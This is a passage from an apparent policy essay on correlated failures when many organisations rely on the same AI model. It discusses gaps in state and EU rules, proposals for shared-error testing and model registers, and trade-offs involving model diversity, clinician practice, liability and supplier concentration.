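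The three state laws would probably miss many small, correlated errors. Suppose companies use one model for 100 million decisions a year, and a flaw makes 1% of them wrong at a cost of $2,000 each. The losses would total $2 billion, spread over a million separate incidents. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition also covers only certain kinds of event, such as help with making weapons of mass destruction, and not ordinary mistakes. Illinois's audits might uncover weak testing at one developer, but an auditor who examines developers one at a time is unlikely to find errors they share.

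The EU's high-risk rules fit the problem better because they apply to ordinary uses such as hiring, and their definition of a serious incident includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. But the EU has postponed the rules for hiring and credit by 16 months. Once they apply, each company will still report only its own incidents, so regulators will have to look for errors that several companies share.

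Regulators could test for shared errors by giving the same cases to every major model and publishing how often the models fail together. They could also require employers and lenders to keep registers of the models they use, much as DORA does for technology contracts. Without such registers, Bommasani and colleagues could study repeated rejections only because one vendor's records covered 156 employers.

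### When remedies conflict

Using a variety of models can mean giving up accuracy. Suppose 100 hospitals can either share one AI that fails on 1% of days or split into ten groups of ten, with each group using a different AI that fails independently on 2% of days. The region can cope if up to 20 hospitals lose their AI at once. With the shared AI, the region is overwhelmed on three or four days a year. With ten different AIs, it is overwhelmed about once in three years, although the average hospital loses its AI twice as often.

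Using different models is therefore worth the extra failures in this case, because the hospitals can help one another. If the failures were missed tumours, patients would be better off with the shared AI, since a correct diagnosis at one hospital doesn't help a patient at another. Using different models also requires more testing. If each of ten models needs 3,000 tests, the total is 30,000.

Practice without AI can also cause harm when the AI is better than the person practicing. A doctor who turns it off to stay in practice may miss something it would have caught. Pilots avoid much of this problem by training in simulators. Doctors could sometimes make their own diagnosis before looking at the AI's. This would take longer, but it would give the doctor practice and the patient a second opinion.

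Heavier liability can discourage companies from reporting their mistakes, because the reports might help people sue them. Aviation addresses this by protecting people who report honest errors, but someone harmed by such an error may feel that the company has escaped responsibility.

Strict testing and supplier rules may also leave fewer suppliers. A large developer can afford 300,000 tests more easily than a small one, and banks might prefer officially supervised suppliers. If smaller developers then left the market, each remaining model might be more reliable, but more organisations would fail together when a model went wrong.
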